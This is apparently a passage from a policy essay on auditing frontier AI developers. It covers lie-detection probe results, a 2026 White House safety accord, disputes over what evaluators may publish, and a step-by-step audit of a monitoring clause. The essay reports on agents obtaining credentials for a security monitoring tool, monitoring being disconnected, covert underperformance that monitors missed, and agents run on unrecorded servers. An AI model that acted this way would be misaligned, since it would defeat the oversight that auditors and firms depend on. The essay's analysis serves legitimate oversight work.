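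In another task, the closest of the three to a firm doctoring its evidence, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no output did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters the probe had. Access to the scores and hidden layers helped, because matching activity across several layers would be harder to fake than one answer.

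The lie-detection task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Given a question and a reply, the probe had to classify whether the reply was a lie. Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher lie score to a randomly chosen lie than to a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The averages below are theirs, except the top-left figure, which is calculated from the improvement they report.

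| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer, near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as many transcripts helped the probe slightly less than access to one hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to its score, so a firm worried about theft could give an auditor most of the benefit by revealing a single layer. But results varied by model. From reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, where more data could make up for the missing layers.

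These scores come from lies the researchers had told the models to tell, and the probes had been trained on lies of the same type. On new types of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one type, where a model deliberately picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more data usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new types of lie. Auditors of frontier models care most about deception that nobody has yet labelled, so the drop to 0.67 is more informative for them than the 0.98.

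"Compute" also has a narrower meaning here than in most arguments about audits. The largest probe had about 200,000 parameters and could run on an ordinary laptop, so the results don't show whether auditors need supercomputers to test a frontier model properly. Goyal and colleagues chart the best of 64 runs on the test set, which makes all the settings look somewhat better than they are. They did not vary access to logs, documents or staff, though they suggest that others could extend the method to these.

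### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to set up internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. They also promised outside evaluation and an independent board committee to review internal reports on the controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcement.

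The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they then agreed.

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
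| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and schedule for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

A firm could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. Stan notes that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the five commitments specifies who will receive the auditor's report. The only reviewing body they mention is a committee of the firm's own board. Independent directors can embarrass a chief executive, but they owe their duties to the company, and the accord gives no outside body the power to penalise the firm. In the formal model, auditors deter a firm only if the evidence they find can lead to a penalty.

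The accord still gets auditors into all six companies a year before Illinois law requires any. Some companies had started earlier. Anthropic announced on 18 September that it would embed evaluators from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models during training, follow decisions and talk to staff. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) added that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training.

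Each AI company chooses its own auditor, and Anthropic pays Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. If Accenture spends that much on a service that only a few companies can buy, losing one of those customers will hurt it financially.

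### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people who said both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

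Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, while new evaluators must let it review and approve their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve entire reports, and that it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

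The companies have good security reasons for some secrecy. A report explaining how a model got past a monitor could help someone do the same. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models from it and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. These risks justify withholding a technique or a password, but not the conclusion that a monitor failed.

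Trade secrets are harder to separate from findings. The amount of computing power behind a model is commercially sensitive, but it also indicates how capable the next model may be. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions. Cost is the weakest objection for the largest firms. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. A small developer might be unable to afford an equally thorough audit.

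A firm's power to veto the publication of a report can affect even the reports it approves, because an evaluator who expects a dispute over a finding may soften it in the first draft. The veto also makes the absence of a published report hard to interpret. The same problem arose in New York, where some employers paid for hiring audits and then declined to post them.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report suggests a workable middle course. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was low. METR (2026) published both its original review of that argument and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, with an appendix on how the two differed, so readers could see how the assessment had changed. OpenAI's practice of letting evaluators mention large cuts is less informative, because readers learn that something was removed but not whether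 it was alarming. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted report and sending the full text to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. Always sending the full text to a regulator would be safer, since a board has its own reasons to keep bad news quiet.

### Who should appoint and judge the auditors

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose what access they had, do no other significant business with the firm and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions are sensible, but the rule on payment would not have addressed the main problem in Gujarat, where a strict auditor risked losing the client.

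Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund removes that threat, and the Gujarat trial is good evidence for doing so as part of a package of measures. Anthropic's stated preference for pooled money suggests that at least one firm would not oppose the funding change. A public body could avoid the waste of frequent reassignment by appointing an auditor for a fixed, nonrenewable term of several years that the firm cannot end. The auditor would then have little reason to please the firm, though nobody has tried this with AI.

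An assigned auditor can still be careless. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole in the accord. (Her company sells AI assurance, so it might well do better in a market with strict accreditation.) Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The precedent is discouraging in one respect, because the board was already operating when most of the companies in Rice and Weber's sample failed to report their weak controls.

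Someone also has to oversee a standards board, and both industry and government control carry risks. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed creating a board for the industry. These firms have the expertise to write good standards quickly, but courts and officials might then accept those standards as the definition of compliance, as Edelman found with employers' grievance procedures. On the government side, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A board with members from several sources, fixed terms and its own income would be less exposed to pressure from industry or government.

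Goyal and colleagues cite the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, as a proposal for federal audit requirements on frontier AI companies. A legal duty would improve on the accord by making it harder for a firm to drop its auditor when the findings become awkward. How much the audits improved would depend on who appoints the auditor and what happens after a bad report. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation, so the bill's supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

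### Auditing one clause on monitoring

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed in the accord on controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Suppose a firm copies this clause into its framework, and an auditor has to confirm that the firm met it in a given month.

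An auditor first needs the firm to define "critical areas" and "unexpected", because both terms could mean almost anything. A firm that defines them after seeing the results can choose definitions that it meets. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions on which its assessment depended. METR also saw unredacted internal material, including a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. It could not publish the checklist answers, but written answers are useful even if they stay private, since a firm can't easily disown them later.

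| What the auditor has to establish | Records, logs and tests |
|---|---|
| What the clause covers | A list of critical areas and permitted systems, dated before the month began |
| That the monitor exists | Its code and settings; an interview with an engineer who maintains it |
| That it ran on every agent | The computing cluster's record of all jobs, matched against the monitor's own log; network connection records |
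| That nobody switched it off | A history of changes to the settings, with approvals; records of outages |
| That staff acted on alerts | A random sample of alerts, with the times and the decisions taken |
| That it catches unauthorised access | Attempts that the auditor plants, aimed at a decoy server |
| That it acts in time | The times of each attempt and each halt |

The job records and network records must come from systems that the agents cannot alter. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so a log that someone could edit with such credentials would be weak evidence. The settings history matters because, by some accounts, monitoring had been disconnected in some of OpenAI's earlier tests.

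Suppose, using invented figures, that the cluster ran 50,000 agent jobs in the month and the monitor logged 46,000 of them, or 92%. The auditor plants 200 attempts to reach the decoy server among the monitored jobs. The monitor flags 180, or 90%, but halts the agent before it connects in only 150, or 75%. If real attempts are as common in unmonitored jobs as in monitored ones, the firm stops 0.92 × 0.75 = 69% of them in time, though it could truthfully report a detection rate of 90%. With 200 planted attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 93%. Planting 1,000 would narrow the range to about two percentage points either side.

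The auditor should instruct the agent to avoid detection in some of the planted attempts and report those results separately. An agent told only to contact a forbidden server may do so openly, and a monitor that catches it might miss a more careful agent. For example, OpenAI's first layer of monitoring hardly ever caught Astra when testers told it to underperform covertly. A model that hides its actions on its own initiative might use different methods, so planted attempts can't establish how often the monitor would catch it.

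An auditor could examine the definitions, the code and the firm's account of its tests at something like AAL-1. Matching the job records against the monitor's log requires the wider access of AAL-2. Neither level protects the auditor against a firm that runs agents on machines missing from the job records. Cloud suppliers' invoices and the data centres' electricity use would expose a large omission, but not a few rented servers, which are enough to run an agent.
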